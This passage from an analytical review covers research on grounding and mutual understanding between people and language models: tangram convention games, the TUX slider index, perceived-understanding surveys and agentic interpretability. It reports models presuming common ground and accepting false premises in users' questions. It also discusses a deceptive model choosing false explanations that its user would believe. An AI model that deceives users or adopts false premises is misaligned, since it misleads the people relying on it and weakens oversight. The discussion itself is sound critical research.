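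The human figure leaves out 35.5% of the 200 games that people played. The researchers dropped these games because the speakers kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the instructions required it. The researchers may well be right, but the exclusion means that the models' target was the behaviour of only those people who formed conventions.

Hua and colleagues also point out that people shorten their descriptions to save effort, whereas their models learned to imitate the pattern and have no effort to save. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) addresses that gap by basing the training of a version of Gemma 3 on success and cost. At first this model couldn't produce distinct descriptions of different tangrams, let alone form conventions for them, and the researchers had to retrain the part that processes images.

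Success in these games doesn't prove that two models have built common ground. Psychologists use the term *conceptual pact* for an agreement between particular partners to describe something in a particular way. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) concludes that agents built on multimodal models can succeed without forming such pacts. Two copies of one model might both think of an ice skater on first seeing the figure, and so understand each other without negotiating a description. Replacing the listener halfway through would help to distinguish this from a pact, because a speaker who has a pact with the old partner should go back to a fuller description for the new one.

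### What models take for granted

In everyday use, it matters more whether a model checks what its user means. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison by Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were 77.5% less likely than people to include grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, in a dialogue. The models often assumed common ground instead.

Presuming can do harm when a question contains a false assumption. Suppose someone asks a model why a minister resigned, and the minister is still in office. A model that offers reasons has accepted the resignation into the common ground, and the user has more reason to believe it. The same paper, which studies political questions of this kind, holds that a model should signal the problem if it can't verify the assumption.

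The 77.5% figure comes from dialogue that models generated, and logs of real use could look different because users can correct some misunderstandings themselves. If a model never asks what "shorter" means but the user replies "no, half a page", the two have still grounded the request, though the user had to make the correction. Anyone who counts grounding in logs therefore has to look at the user's next message as well as the model's questions. Even then, a user who leaves without complaint may have been satisfied, given up, or left with a wrong answer.

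The usual signs of understanding are also less informative when they come from a model. Between people, a relevant reply is good evidence of understanding because it is hard to produce without having understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledged that, even between people, someone who carries on may have misunderstood or may be pretending. A language model can produce a relevant-looking reply to almost anything, so its reply is much weaker evidence that it has understood.

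Getting models to ask more questions is the obvious remedy, but *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who have answered a model's clarifying questions feel better understood and then check its answer less carefully. Grounding a request only establishes what the user wants. A model asked for the dose of a medicine can sensibly ask for the patient's weight first and still give the wrong dose.

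### The Tacit Understanding Index

Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, try to measure understanding that needs no conversation at all. They adapted the party game *Wavelength*, in which players place things on a scale between two opposites. A person and an AI agent each place the same items separately, and the Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) is the average closeness of their answers:

TUX = average of (1 − |person's placement − agent's placement|),

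where every placement is between 0 and 1. Three of the study's six main items appear below with invented answers.

| Item | Scale from 0 to 1 | Person | Agent | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Calm to crowded | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bungee jumping | Stressful to thrilling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Planning a weekend trip | Detailed itinerary to go with the flow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

This pair's TUX is 0.7.

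The study had 241 human participants and 200 agents, each a language model answering as an invented person with a life story. People and agents filled in the same questionnaires about personality and reasoning. As Li and colleagues expected, people scored higher with agents whose traits resembled theirs. The average TUX was 0.667 with the most similar agent and 0.651 across all agents (p < 0.001).

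The level of these scores is not evidence of understanding, because two people who each set a slider at random, with every position equally likely, would also average 0.667. An agent that always chose the middle would average 0.75 against such a person. Real answers aren't spread evenly, so the agents were not necessarily guessing, but the only evidence of understanding is the gap between 0.667 and 0.651. That gap is about three points on the slider people used, which ran from −100 to 100. Li and colleagues also chose Qwen3-14B from their four models for the main analysis partly because it showed the largest gap, so the result may make the measure look better than it is.

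They then tried to predict TUX from differences between the person and the agent. A single measure of overall difference in traits explained 7% of the variation. Separate measures of eight traits and five decision-making styles explained 12%, and adding the person's confidence in their own answers raised this to 19%. But confidence is a characteristic of the person alone. Confident people tended to choose more extreme positions on the slider, which were further from most agents' answers, so TUX partly reflects this tendency.

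A more basic problem is that TUX measures similarity rather than understanding. A woman who finds beaches calm may know that her brother finds them crowded. They would score badly on that item although she understands him, while two strangers who both happened to choose 0.5 would score 1. The instructions add to the problem because Li and colleagues asked people to guess where a like-minded peer would put each item but asked the agents for their own view. The game would come much closer to measuring understanding if each side had to predict the *other's* placement.

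### Asking people whether they feel understood

Another approach is to ask people directly. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) cites work by Liang and Banks (2025) on perceived shared understanding with AI. Liang and Banks identify dimensions that include how fluent the exchange is, how aware the system seems of the context, whether the two sides act in line with each other, and how much the person worries about the system's limitations.

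Such a questionnaire records how an actual exchange seemed to the person in it, which TUX can't do. It would miss every misunderstanding that nobody noticed. The user who asked about the minister's resignation might give the conversation high marks for fluency and context because the model went along with the mistake. As with ratings of explanations, a feeling of shared understanding has to be checked against a test. The questionnaire also covers only the person's side, and mutual understanding needs grounds on both sides.

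Ueno proposes keeping a record of those grounds. Suppose a person and a chatbot come to use a raccoon emoji for mishaps that nobody could have prevented. The system would store who proposed this meaning, whether the other side accepted it, and how it changed, so that either could use the emoji months later without explaining it. In the prototype, a language model sorts pieces of the conversation into kinds of evidence, and fixed rules in ordinary code decide whether to update the symbol, so the chatbot can't establish a meaning just by announcing it. The prototype is partial, and Ueno reports no test of whether the design improves understanding. Like the tags in the previous section, the record would show only declared agreement.

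### A model that teaches people about itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want to turn conversation into a way of understanding the model itself. Most interpretability methods treat the model as an object to inspect. In *agentic interpretability*, the model helps with the explaining, and the method has three properties:

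- **Proactive assistance.** The model doesn't just answer questions. It offers clarifications and suggests what to look at next.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding builds up over a long exchange in which both sides can go back and correct things.
- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses it to help the user form a picture of the model.

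A model's information about a user can be as simple as the fact that they know nothing about gravitational waves. Without any such information, the model has to guess what to explain, or explain everything.

In their main example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. Grandmasters in the chess study had to learn from its moves alone. The talking version might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new word for one of its concepts, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could also ask why a tempting move was wrong. Kim and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no experiment.

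The first objection Kim and colleagues discuss is that the model may deceive its user. They agree that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and they recommend inspecting the model's internals when the stakes are high. They add that in 2025, when they were writing, most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. That is a reason to start early, but it gives no way to tell when the period has ended. A deceptive model could also use a good picture of its user to choose false explanations the user would be likely to believe.

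Kim and colleagues also suggest making deception harder with "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the model while talking to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can observe. This could catch careless lies. But to spot a contradiction, researchers need some idea of what the part they changed was doing, and different analyses of the same network often disagree about that.

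Another objection is that a conversation leaves no fixed explanation for others to check. A saliency map or a list of rules is the same for everyone who looks at it, so people can criticise it and perhaps reach a consensus. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and that people can help to improve it. This would give others something to read, but it would not make the summary faithful, and two users who asked different questions could get different summaries of the same model. The summary would be more useful if it included predictions about the model's behaviour that people outside the conversation could test.

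Evaluation is harder still because the person's replies are part of the method, a property Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The explanation changes with the person, so researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or vary one thing at a time. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues propose measuring its effects, and they separate two aims.

If the aim of a conversation is to improve the model, researchers can check whether the model behaves more as people want afterward. When a person is trying to learn from the model, researchers can measure simulatability, which here means how well the person predicts the model's judgments on new examples after the conversation. A judgment might be whether an output is a good response to an input. Where nobody can query the model's judgments, researchers can use results instead, such as whether a chess player's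 rating goes up.

The measure of learning needs the same precautions as tests of written explanations, including a comparison group. Kim and colleagues also propose using language models in place of people while developing a method, but Hong and Roth found that such stand-ins were a poor guide to people's predictions.

Researchers could have one person talk to the model and another read the transcript, then ask both to predict the model's verdicts on the same new cases. Many people could read the same transcript, so the reading half of the experiment would be easy to repeat. If the people who talked to the model predicted no better than the readers, the model's understanding of its user would have added little that a good written explanation couldn't.
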